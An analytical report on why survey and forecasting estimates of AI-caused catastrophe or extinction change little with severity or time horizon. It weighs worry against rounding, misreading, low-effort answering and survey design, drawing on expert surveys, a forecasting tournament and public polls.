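# Why survey probabilities barely change with severity or time horizon: explanations other than worry

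## What is a flat probability answer, and why is it read as worry?

Researchers who survey opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) often ask for the probability that it will cause a catastrophe. Their questions differ in severity (how bad the outcome is) and time horizon (the period within which it must happen). A flat answer is a stated probability that changes little or not at all when the severity or time horizon changes. For example, a respondent might give 5% to both "AI kills at least a tenth of humanity" and "AI kills everyone", whether the deadline is 2050 or 2100.

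Her 5% may express how worried she is about AI, given as a percentage only because the question asked for one. Some respondents may well answer that way. But people can also put the same figure in all four boxes because they are hurrying, see little difference between 1% and 0.1%, round their answers, say "fifty-fifty" when they mean "I don't know", or misread the question.

### What equal answers commit a person to

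Two rules of probability apply to her answers. The worse outcome cannot be likelier than the milder one that contains it, since any future in which AI kills everyone is also a future in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. And the longer period cannot be less likely than the shorter, since whatever happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100. In symbols:

P(everyone dies) ≤ P(at least a tenth die)

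P(catastrophe by 2050) ≤ P(catastrophe by 2100)

Both are cases of the extension rule, which says that an event is at least as probable as any event it includes. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) treats this as the most basic qualitative law of probability. Tversky and Kahneman add that, outside games of chance and random sampling, probability theory constrains only how a person's beliefs fit together, not what anyone should believe about a particular event.

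Neither rule forbids equal answers, so the respondent has not contradicted herself. But if she gives 5% to both "at least a tenth" and "everyone", she is committed to the view that every AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity goes on to kill the rest. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes the same point about pandemics. It says that a forecaster who gives 5% to a pandemic by 2100 and 5% to human extinction from a pandemic by 2100 must think that pandemics always end in extinction. Likewise, equal answers for 2050 and 2100 imply that there is no chance of a first catastrophe between those years.

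Together, the four answers imply an even narrower view. "AI kills everyone by 2050" is included in each of the other three events, so if all four have a 5% probability, none is left for a disaster that stops short of extinction or for any disaster after 2050. Somebody could believe this. She might think that a hostile AI would either kill everyone at once or never attack, and that if humanity is still alive in 2050, it will have learned to control its machines. This view is coherent but unusual, and it seems unlikely that most people who write 5% four times have it in mind.

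How far the answers should differ depends on what the person believes about the risk. If the risk is a constant 2% per decade, the chance of getting through five decades without a catastrophe is 0.98^5, or about 90.4%, so the chance of a catastrophe in that time is about 9.6%. If the respondent above believes the yearly risk is constant from the start of 2027, a 5% chance by the end of 2050 implies about a 14.6% chance by the end of 2100, and a second answer of 5% is far too low.

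If the risk is 2% in the first decade and halves with each decade after that, the total is 3.5% over three decades and 3.8% over five, and it never reaches 4%. A careful person who believes this would be right to give an almost flat answer. Answers about severity depend similarly on what share of the catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity would kill everyone. If half would, a 5% probability of losing a tenth of humanity implies a 2.5% probability of extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an extinction probability is informative when, among other things, its time horizon and endpoint are clear. Even when both are clear, a reader who does not know how the respondent expects the risk to develop cannot tell how much her answers should have changed.

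### Why dread might stay the same

The case for reading flat answers as worry starts from the affect heuristic, the habit of judging how likely or risky something is by how one feels about it. In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) use "affect" to mean the goodness or badness a person feels in response to a thing, consciously or not. Dread of AI is affect in this sense.

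In his Nobel lecture, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman treats the affect heuristic as an instance of attribute substitution. When people are asked for a quantity that is hard to assess, they assess a related one that comes to mind more easily and translate the result onto the scale they were given. On his account, jurors who set punitive damages convert outrage into dollars. A survey respondent could similarly convert dread into a percentage, even if she understands what "probability" means. The dread comes to mind quickly and seems relevant, and she does not notice that she has answered a different question.

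Kahneman illustrates why the feeling would not grow with the number of deaths with his best-known example, migrating birds that drown in oil ponds. Separate groups of people said how much their households would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and the average amounts were $80, $78 and $88. He explains that people picture one exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers and decide what to pay based on that picture, not the number of birds. In *Cognitive biases*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky applies this to global disasters and writes that people feel very little more about a hundred million deaths than about ten million.

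Deciding how much to pay for birds is different from estimating a probability, so the analogy also has to explain how a feeling becomes a percentage. If a question about AI makes respondents picture machines overrunning a city, the picture may be much the same whether the question mentions a tenth of humanity or all of it, and it probably has no date. Respondents who feel the same dread each time and convert it into a percentage would then give the same answer.

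### The inference in four premises

Laid out in full, the argument from flat answers to worry runs like this:

1. The answers are flat.
2. A considered belief about the risk would have varied with the severity and the time horizon.
3. Worry about AI does not vary with them.
4. Nothing else commonly produces the same flatness.

If all four hold, worry is the natural explanation of the answers. The psychologist Melissa Finucane makes a similar inference. She counts insensitivity to scope and neglect of probability among the phenomena that support the view that feelings influence judgments of risk, though she calls that support "fragmented".

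Readers can check whether the answers are flat by looking at the published numbers. Most people's considered beliefs would plausibly have varied with severity or time horizon, though the halving example shows that this isn't always true.

Some evidence counts against the claim that worry does not vary. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues that fear is largely insensitive to how probable a bad event is, but also reports that fear does respond to how large and how near the event is. People who expected a stronger electric shock showed more arousal. In one experiment, people waited 1, 3 or 12 minutes for a shock, and the shorter the wait, the higher their heart rate and reported anxiety. Minutes in a laboratory are a poor guide to the difference between 2050 and 2100, and dread of something decades away may be constant. But if fear of AI behaves as fear does in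 these experiments, a respondent who simply reported her fear would give a *higher* number to extinction than to the death of a tenth of humanity, and a higher number to the nearer date. Those answers would break the rules of probability, but they would not be flat.

*Too Worried to Judge* (Colomé, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Tubau, 2018) cites earlier work in which people gave higher probability estimates when the consequences were more severe. The proposed reason was caution, since underestimating a grave risk is dangerous. On this account, the effect should appear only where people can act on the estimate. A flat answer might result if severity raises people's estimates while their awareness that extinction is the narrower event lowers them by about as much.

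"Worry" could also mean more than one thing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses expected loss as the probability of an event times the average loss if it happens. Suppose someone gives a 5% probability to the death of at least a tenth of humanity and 2.5% to the death of everyone. Extinction is half as probable, but if the milder disasters she has in mind kill about a tenth of humanity, it is roughly ten times as deadly. She can sensibly be more concerned about extinction while thinking it less likely. Ratings of concern therefore need not follow probabilities in either direction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, acknowledges that a high concern rating for one of its scenarios might mean that the scenario is disastrous, likely, or both.

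This report concerns the fourth premise, that nothing else commonly produces the same flatness. The other premises prove little without it, because an observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Yudkowsky calls the affect heuristic the most widely accepted explanation of results like the bird study's, but he lists two others. One is that people pay enough to get a warm glow, whatever the number of birds. The other is that they have a sum in mind for "the environment" and give it in answer to any question about the environment. This second explanation easily applies to AI. A person may have a stock figure for "AI disaster", perhaps one she once read, and give it in answer to every question on the subject, whether or not the subject frightens her.

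Kahneman's lecture also describes stronger evidence of substitution. In an experiment he ran with Tversky, graduate students read a sketch of a fictitious student, Tom W., and a list of nine fields of study. One group ranked the fields by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each, and a second group ranked them by how likely he was to be in each. The researchers had written the sketch to fit the less populated fields, so sensible rankings of likelihood should have correlated negatively with resemblance. Instead, the two sets of average rankings correlated at .97. This is persuasive because the researchers measured the suspected substitute separately and found that the probability judgments matched it. A flat answer comes with no such second measurement, so it shows that the probability did not vary with severity or time, but not what the respondent based it on.

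### Where the rival explanations enter

Survey researchers divide answering a question into four steps. In Krosnick's version (*Survey Research*, 1999), respondents interpret the question (understanding), search their memories for relevant information (recalling), combine what they find into a judgment (judging), and translate that judgment into one of the permitted answers (reporting). A difference between "a tenth" and "everyone" shows up in the data only if it is preserved through all four steps.

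Misreading the wording is a problem of understanding. A respondent who takes both questions to be about "an AI disaster" may recall and judge carefully and still give the same number twice, because she thinks she was asked the same question twice. *Disentangling individual differences in cognitive response mechanisms for rating scale items* (Alagöz, Meiser and Khorramdel, 2025) describes a less careful form of this, in which people who put little effort into comprehension answer to the general theme of the questionnaire and do not adjust for the particular item. The paper is about agree–disagree scales, but nothing in the description seems specific to them.

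Low effort can weaken any step in answering a survey question, but it affects recall and judgment most. Krosnick calls settling for a merely good-enough answer "satisficing". In its strong form, respondents skip recall and judgment and pick an answer that looks reasonable, without comparing an outcome that affects a tenth of humanity with one that affects all of it.

A poor grasp of small probabilities affects how respondents judge likelihood. A respondent may understand that extinction is the narrower event, and would say so if asked, but she has no clear sense of how 5% differs from 1%, or 1% from one in a thousand, so she has no basis for choosing a lower number. Worry, if it is the cause, affects the same step, which is one reason the two are hard to tell apart.

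Rounding happens when a respondent reports her judgment. She thinks the probability is 4% for one question and 6% for the other, but writes 5% for both. A "fifty-fifty" answer also arises in reporting, but its cause comes earlier, because the respondent has formed no judgment and writes 50% only to fill the space for a percentage.

Each of these explanations undermines the inference from flat answers to worry in a different way. A respondent who rounds has a belief that varies, one who misreads the question has a considered belief that doesn't vary but is about an event the researcher never meant, and one who hurries may have no belief at all. Some of these explanations are also compatible with worry. Slovic and colleagues, in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, point out that consulting a feeling is easier than weighing reasons, especially when a judgment is complex or mental resources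 are short. A tired respondent facing a hard question about the end of the world might therefore fall back on dread. Low effort would explain why she took a shortcut, and worry would explain which shortcut she took. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, similarly treats satisficing as a supplement to the four-step model, since it adds the motives that the model leaves out.

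### One person twice, or two groups once

Researchers can test for flatness within subjects, by asking the same person several versions of a question, or between subjects, by randomly assigning different people to different versions. The respondent who answered 5% four times is a within-subject case. Much of the evidence is between-subject. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for example, no respondent saw more than one of the three extinction questions whose medians people now compare.

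The choice affects what people answer. When a respondent sees "a tenth" and then "everyone", the change hints that the answer should change too. Kahneman and Tversky (1982) warned about such hints in *On the study of statistical intuitions*. In his lecture, Kahneman goes further, arguing that varying several factors in front of the same person is an especially bad way to look for neglect, because it signals that every one of them matters. He adds that people in these experiments typically start from their first intuition and adjust it slightly. So a respondent who gives 5% for a tenth and 4% for everyone may have worked out a difference, or may only have noticed that the researcher expected one.

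People can easily keep two thresholds on a single scale in order when they see both at once. Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 Stanford undergraduates about a runner whose best mile was 4:06, and none ranked "under 4 minutes" as more probable than "under 4:06". Severity is much the same kind of scale. The students had to rank the two outcomes, so the result doesn't show how far apart they thought the probabilities were.

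When separate groups judge two events, even the order of the average probabilities can be wrong. At a forecasting congress in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some of the 115 participants for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked the others for the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. The geometric means were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The groups' answers broke the extension rule, because the narrower event was rated more than three times as likely. No forecaster contradicted himself, since each judged only one of the events, and we don't know how any one of them would have answered both questions.

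A flat group result does not show that individuals give flat answers. Suppose a random half of a sample is asked about 2050 and the other half about 2100, and both halves have a median of 5%. Each person has given only one number, so the result does not show whether anyone would give the same number for both dates. Because the halves were assigned at random, it does support the conclusion that changing the date did not move the group median much.

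Having everyone answer both versions doesn't settle the matter either if only the medians are published. Suppose five people give 1, 2, 5, 10 and 30% for 2050, and the same five, in the same order, give 3, 4, 5, 20 and 50% for 2100. The median is 5% both times, although four of the five raised their estimates and three of those four at least doubled theirs. The median can also change when most answers don't. If the answers for 2050 are 1, 5, 5, 10 and 10%, and only one person changes their answer for 2100, from 5% to 10%, the median doubles. The published figures then make the group appear to have taken careful account of the date, although four of the five gave flat answers.

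## How flat are the published estimates of AI catastrophe?

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI provides the clearest case of equal answers. Researchers who estimated the chance that AI would ever cause human extinction, or something about as bad, gave a median of 5%, and so did those who estimated the chance of it within 100 years. Other groups' estimates vary a great deal, in one case by a factor of several thousand between the nearest date and the furthest. The probabilities people give for AI disasters are therefore not generally flat, and even the Expert Survey's result is less flat than its medians suggest.

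### One question in three versions

The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in October 2023. It invited people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered them $50 to take part. The invitation did not mention risk, to avoid attracting mainly people who were already worried. AI Impacts received replies from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those invited.

Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction, at random. All three asked for the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general question named "future AI advances" as the cause and set no time limit. The 100-year question was identical except that it ended with "within the next 100 years". The control question named a more specific cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and again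 set no time limit. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives these results:

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Control, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The 100-year limit did not change the median, but the mean was 1.8 percentage points lower. The answers varied so widely that, with samples of this size, the margin of error on that difference is about two points either way. The limit may have had no effect on the mean, or it may have lowered it by nearly four points. Rounding to 5% can also hide small changes in the median.

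A small drop is surprising only if respondents expected much of the risk to come late, because the 100-year limit excludes only catastrophes after about 2123. The survey's forecasts give mixed evidence on whether they did. Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2047. If the danger begins around then, most of it probably falls within the 100 years. Other respondents forecast when every *occupation* could be automated, which sounds like nearly the same thing, but their combined forecast reached an even chance only in 2116. Anyone who thinks about AI in terms of occupations should put a good part of the risk after the limit and give a clearly lower answer to the 100-year question.

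That gap of about 70 years also counts against the idea that these researchers ignore how a question is worded, as does another result from the same survey. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. For machines that outdo people at every task, the first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

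They also changed their answers with the time horizon when the subject was not a catastrophe. AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely it was that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years and within thirty years of such machines arriving. The medians were 20% and 80%. For machines vastly better than people at every profession, the medians were 10% and 60%. Each respondent gave both numbers in the same question, which made it obvious that the second should be higher, and two years against thirty is a much starker contrast than 100 years against no limit. Still, AI researchers can clearly give different numbers for different periods.

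### A narrower event with a higher number

The control question got higher answers than the general one, although it describes a narrower event. Its median was twice as high, and its mean was 3.2 points higher, which is more than chance would usually produce. If humanity dies out because people could not control advanced AI, AI advances caused the extinction, so by the extension rule the control question should have received an equal or lower probability. The 2022 wave had the same pattern in much smaller groups, with a median of 5% and a mean of 15.7% for the general question, and 10% and 20.5% for the control question.

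Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made the same kind of error about Poland in 1982. Naming a route to disaster may make the disaster easier to believe in, or respondents may have understood the question about control in a way that AI Impacts did not intend. Either way, the result counts against the suggestion that people have a stock figure for "AI disaster" and give it whatever the question. If everyone did that, randomly assigned groups would have given much the same answers to both questions.

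### The missing test of severity

All three extinction questions name the same outcome, so comparing them cannot show whether severity matters. The closest thing to a second level of severity is in another question, where AI Impacts asked nearly all respondents to assume that machines able to outdo people at every task would exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Among the 2,704 respondents listed in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

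The median for "extremely bad" is the same as for the general extinction question, but the mean is far lower, at 9% against 16.2%. This is odd because "extremely bad" seems to cover more than extinction, and the question assumes the machines will arrive, which ought to raise the answer if it has any effect. The format is probably part of the reason. Respondents who divide 100% among five outcomes have to take every point they give to "extremely bad" from another outcome, while those who write a single number for extinction don't have to think about the alternatives.

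The comparison is a poor test of whether severity affects the answers, because the outcome, the assumption and the format all changed together. It may not even compare two levels of severity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests that the answers might be similar because most respondents had extinction or permanent disempowerment in mind when they answered the "extremely bad" question. If so, equal medians are what one should expect from attentive respondents.

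The same respondents answered both kinds of question, and AI Impacts has released the anonymised data, so anyone could count how many of them gave the same figure twice.

### Robust or insensitive?

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in *FAQ* (2025) that the finding of at least a 5% risk is robust because four differently worded questions produced medians of 5% or 10%.

That argument works only if the four questions should have similar answers. If a careful person would have given clearly different numbers, the agreement is suspicious. The four medians are consistent with a stable belief about AI, but also with a habit of giving about the same figure whatever the details.

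The figure has also been stable over time. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machines that outdo people at every task moved 13 years earlier, while the median for extinction with no time limit stayed at 5%. These results are compatible, because a person can expect the machines sooner without thinking them more dangerous. A question with a fixed near deadline would be more informative. In October 2025, Grace described the results of a 2024 wave as "coming soon", but the AI Impacts blog had no newer post by mid-April 2026.

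The question itself does not make people say 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the general question to an audience at Harvard before an event about AI risk. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. The difference from the AI researchers has several possible causes, because these people had chosen to attend the event, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later. The higher answers also don't show whether estimates are flat, since a person can repeat 50% across severities and time horizons as easily as 5%.

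### Forecasters who saw every date

The largest differences come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. By Williams's count, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about near-term events. Participants made forecasts on their own and then in teams, and they could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, so for dates after 2030 the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

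The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Hadshar gives the median probabilities that AI would cause each of these:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
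| Catastrophe, superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

For 2100, the AI experts' median probability of catastrophe is four times their median for extinction, and the superforecasters' is between five and six times theirs. For 2030, the ratios are about 18 for the experts and about 100 for the superforecasters. The estimates vary even more with the date than with severity. The experts' median for catastrophe is 34 times as high for 2100 as for 2030, and the superforecasters' median for extinction is 3,800 times as high.

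The experts' medians for catastrophe make sense if read as one person's beliefs. They imply a risk of roughly 0.04% a year up to 2030, 0.24% a year from 2030 to 2050, and 0.15% a year after that. Someone might arrive at these numbers by thinking that AI is unlikely to be very dangerous before 2030, will be most dangerous in the two decades after that, and will become somewhat safer once people have learned to live with it. The change in the severity ratio makes sense too, since an early, weaker AI might kill a tenth of humanity but would have more trouble killing everyone. But the medians combine many experts' answers, and perhaps no individual expert held this exact view.

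The ratio between the probabilities of catastrophe and extinction was even higher among the forecasters who best predicted other people's answers. Among the 16 superforecasters in the top fifth on that measure, the medians for 2100 were 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, a ratio of about 21. Among experts in the top fifth, the ratio was about 12, but there were only five of them.

Forecasters distinguished catastrophe from extinction for risks in general, not only for AI. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

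Unlike survey respondents, these people had months to think and colleagues to argue with. The question also asked them for probabilities by 2030, 2050 and 2100 together, so Kahneman's objection to showing one person several versions fully applies. The tournament therefore shows that people can produce well-ordered estimates of AI risk under these conditions, but not what the same people would have said if each had been asked one question with one date.

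The levels are also out of date. The forecasters last changed their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and many of them might now give far more than 0.01% for a catastrophe by 2030. That doesn't affect the comparison between their answers, because they gave them under the same conditions and with the same knowledge.

### A nearly flat answer from careful people

One of the experts' comparisons was almost flat. In a survey after the tournament, the institute told participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as much) had arrived by 2070. It then asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. The median of the 23 experts who answered rose only from 6% to 7%, while the superforecasters' median rose from 1% to 3%.

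The experts seem to have paid attention to dates, since their median probability of extinction by AI in the tournament itself was 150 times as high for 2100 as for 2030. An extra century probably added little to their estimates because they expected an AI capable of killing everyone to do so within a few decades of its arrival or not at all.

The tournament's follow-up makes the Expert Survey's 100-year comparison look less suspicious. In the survey, the mean with the 100-year limit was 89% of the mean without it. In the follow-up, the experts' median for 2100 was 86% of their median for 2200. The close match is partly luck, since one comparison uses means and the other medians, the periods differ, and 23 people is a small group. But the follow-up does show that people who have spent months on the subject can give near-equal answers about the distant future. A limit of 10 or 20 years would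 have tested the Expert Survey's respondents better, because a considered estimate for so short a period should be much lower than one with no limit.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the tournament's strongest proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If these people had simply turned a constant worry into a percentage, their short-run forecasts should have stood out as well. Karger and colleagues favour the explanation that people search more freely for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. So a worried forecaster's answers may vary with the date for reasons that have little to do with how she thinks the risk will develop.

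### What the public has had a chance to say

The public's answers are harder to judge, because pollsters have often asked about only one outcome and one date. In June 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. From 2,407 people's answers, it estimated that the median among all adults was 15% and the mean was 26%, but that the most common answer was about 1% and 13% of adults would say exactly zero. The median is thus a poor summary of what a typical American says, because it lies between the many people near zero and a long tail of people who gave high numbers.

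The poll cannot show whether these answers were flat, because each respondent gave only one. On a separate question about worry, an estimated 68% of adults worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all. A median of 15% for the end of humanity within a long lifetime seems inconsistent with so little worry, if the percentage is meant to measure worry. The two could still be compatible, because a person might rarely think about AI but feel real dread when a pollster asks her about extinction.

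In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked about two periods, with verbal options instead of percentages. It estimated that 9% of American adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. Taken together, the public's answers clearly varied with the time horizon.

The share of people who thought extinction at least moderately likely more than doubled over the longer period, from 9% to 22%, but most people may have given the same answer for both periods. Rethink Priorities appears to have asked the same 2,444 people about both. If it did, and if none of them rated extinction as less likely over the longer period, then 9% chose "moderately likely" or higher both times, 13% moved up to that level, and 78% stayed below it both times. Some of the 78% may have moved from "not at all likely" to "slightly likely", and some may have given the same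 answer twice.

We can learn even less from a single question with verbal options. Rethink Priorities describes a YouGov poll from about the same time in which 17% of respondents said AI was "very likely" to cause human extinction and 27% said "somewhat likely". The question set no time limit, and each person again gave only one answer.

Even if YouGov had asked again with a deadline, its answer options would have been too broad to show many changes. AI Impacts defined "unlikely" on one of its verbal scales as a probability of 10–40%. Someone whose estimate fell from 35% to 12% would choose "unlikely" both times, and their answers would look flat despite a drop of about two-thirds. YouGov's options had no numbers attached, so one person's "somewhat likely" might mean 60% and another's 5%.

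Even "not at all likely" does not reliably mean zero. Rethink Priorities estimated that 66% of Americans would have chosen that option in its April poll, but that only 13% would have given a probability of exactly zero in June. The June question had a later deadline, which would account for some of the difference. Many people probably also choose "not at all likely" when they would write 1% or 2% if asked for a number.

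Another YouGov result is more suggestive. When asked how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, 18% of people said "very concerned" and 28% "somewhat concerned", almost the same as the 17% and 27% for likelihood. We would expect similar totals if people answered both questions from the same feeling. But the totals don't show whether the same people chose matching options, and someone who really believes that extinction is likely has good reason to be concerned. Rethink Priorities also points out that this question about concern, like the Expert Survey's, was ambiguous.

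Some polls don't ask for a likelihood. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An estimated 9% of the British public would name AI without prompting. This kind of question helps show what comes to mind when people think about extinction, but someone who lists AI might give it a probability of 50% or of one in a million.

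### Where the answers are flat

The comparisons that bear directly on flatness are these:

| Comparison | Who answered | Same people both times? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction or disempowerment, within 100 years and with no limit | AI researchers, 2023 | No | Medians equal at 5%; means 14.4% and 16.2% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome and extinction or disempowerment | AI researchers, 2023 | Yes, but in different formats | Medians equal at 5%; means 9% and 16.2% |
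| Extinction by 2100 and by 2200, if general AI arrives by 2070 | AI experts, 2022 | Apparently | Medians 6% and 7% |
| The same | Superforecasters, 2022 | Apparently | Medians 1% and 3% |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 and by 2100 | AI experts, 2022 | Yes | Medians 0.35% and 12% |
| AI catastrophe and AI extinction, by 2100 | AI experts, 2022 | Yes | Medians 12% and 3% |
| AI extinction within 10 and within 50 years | American public, 2023 | Apparently | 9% and 22% say at least moderately likely |

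The published estimates show flatness mainly in medians and at distant dates, where a carefully considered belief could also be nearly flat. They are not flat where people compared near dates with far ones, or where the tournament's forecasters compared a catastrophe with extinction.

None of these surveys tested how severity affects ordinary answers. AI Impacts randomly varied the time limit, but neither it nor Rethink Priorities asked one random group about the death of a tenth of humanity and another about the death of everyone, with the same date and response format. The published results also omit the share of individuals who give the same number when the outcome or the date changes, which is the figure that matters most for the argument that flat answers reflect worry.

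## Do respondents repeat a number because they are not trying?

Some respondents probably repeat a number because they are not trying. Someone who wants to finish a questionnaire can type 5 into every box without considering whether the death of everyone is less likely than the death of a tenth of people. Those answers will look the same as the answers of someone whose dread of AI never varies. Low effort is a good explanation for one person repeating a number, but not for separate groups of AI researchers having the same median when each group answered a different version of a question.

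### Answers that are good enough

Krosnick treats effort as a matter of degree. The most careful respondents work thoroughly through all four steps of answering. A weak satisficer takes the same steps less thoroughly. Asked about AI and human extinction, she might recall a film and one news story, then write a number that seems about right. A strong satisficer skips recall and judgment. She looks in the question's wording for a hint of an answer she could defend if challenged, and if she finds none, she picks an answer arbitrarily.

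People can satisfice by taking the first acceptable option in a list, agreeing with whatever the question asserts, choosing something safe such as the midpoint or "don't know", or answering at random. An empty percentage box has no list of options and no assertion to agree with, so a lazy respondent can enter a safe-looking number, a random number or the number she typed last time. Copying the last number always produces identical answers. Weak satisficing may produce nearly identical ones, because a person can notice that extinction is the narrower event and still not bother to work out how much less likely that makes it.

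Krosnick expects more satisficing when the question is hard, when respondents are less able to answer it, and when they are less motivated. Questions about AI catastrophe are hard because nobody can remember such a catastrophe or look up how often they happen. Ability depends partly on whether respondents have practice thinking about the subject and already have an opinion on it. Motivation depends on how much the subject matters to them, whether they think the survey is useful, and how tired they are.

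This suggests a way to tell whether low effort or worry is the main cause of flat answers. People who are worried about AI have a personal stake in the question and should, other things being equal, try harder to answer it. Flat answers should therefore be most common among people who care little about AI if the main cause is low effort, and among the worried if it is worry.

Evidence on who satisfices broadly fits the theory. In *Personality and Survey Satisficing*, Sturgis and Brunton-Smith (2023) analysed British survey data from 36,817 people interviewed at home and about 25,000 members of an online panel. They counted how often each person chose midpoints, said "don't know" or gave the same answer to neighbouring questions, and identified the top tenth on each count. Conscientious and agreeable people were less likely to be in the top tenth for midpoints or repeated answers. In the home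 interviews, the chance of being in the top tenth for repeated answers was about 12% for the least agreeable people and 9% for the most agreeable, while conscientiousness made a difference of only about one percentage point.

People who did better on tests of memory, words and numbers also satisficed less. In the home interviews, the odds of being a heavy straightliner were about 1.7 times as high for people who were "not very interested" in politics as for those who were "very interested". Because the researchers defined satisficers as the top tenth, their figures show who is prone to satisficing but not how common it is.

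Difficulty also seems to matter. *The Effects of Satisficing on Survey Response* (2014), which used questions about political rumours and conspiracy theories, found that satisficers' answers differed from other people's on hard issues but not on easy ones. The differences followed no consistent pattern and looked somewhat random.

### Catching people who don't try

Straightlining, random answering and speeding affect a pair of probabilities differently. A straightliner gives the same answer twice, such as 5% and 5%. Someone who picks whole percentages at random might give 62% and then 17%. Her two answers would match about once in a hundred times and break the extension rule about half the time. Someone who speeds through the survey may do either.

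Researchers usually identify straightliners by looking for long runs of identical answers. Skogen, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Straightlining prevalence across domains of social media use*, looked for such runs among 3,285 Norwegian secondary-school students who rated 64 consecutive statements on five-point scales. They counted anyone with a run of 16 or more as a straightliner, because runs that long were unusual in this group. By that standard, 5.4% of the students were straightliners (8.6% of boys and 2.9% of girls). The long runs tended to come near the end of the series, which fits the idea that people take shortcuts when they are tired.

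The method would help little with a survey that has four questions about AI. Even among the students who were not straightliners, the median longest run of identical answers was seven, so a run of four would look ordinary. Identical answers are more suspicious when people can write any percentage than when they choose from five options, but many people use only a few round numbers.

Timing would have caught few of these straightliners. They took about 29 minutes over the whole survey, against 33 for everyone else.

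Respondents can also sincerely repeat an answer, especially if the questions are about nearly the same thing. To detect carelessness, a survey can reverse some of the questions, so that a person with a consistent opinion has to change her answer. A survey about AI could ask for the probability that humanity dies out by 2100 and, several questions later, for the probability that it survives. A respondent who answers 5% and then 95% may have thought about it, but anyone who writes 5% both times isn't reading.

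Other checks test for inattention directly. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, gave 1,112 Turkish university students a paper questionnaire in which one item told them to mark "Neutral". Of these students, 126 (11.3%) marked something else. Earlier estimates of careless responding range from 3% to 46%, depending on the respondents and the test, but 8–12% is typical. The Turkish figure may be too low, because a student who marked "Neutral" for every item would have passed.

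Even people who answer carefully can be inconsistent. Jenke and King (2026) report in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* that about 25% of respondents give different answers when asked the same question twice. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the figure is about 23% even within a single survey, and stricter filtering of respondents barely reduces it. A respondent who gives 5% for "a tenth" and 4% for "everyone" may therefore have changed her answer for no reason. To measure how many people ignore severity, researchers also need a baseline showing how many repeat their number when the question is exactly the same.

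### Bogus respondents and chatbots

The worst cases of low effort are in online opt-in polls, where people sign themselves up and collect a small reward for each survey. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) describes a test that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran on 11,114 such respondents. Eighteen percent said yes to at least one claim that was almost certainly false for everyone, such as having visited the International Space Station or using a social network that Pew had made up. Mercer notes that checks for answering too fast or giving the same answer to a whole series of questions miss most bogus respondents.

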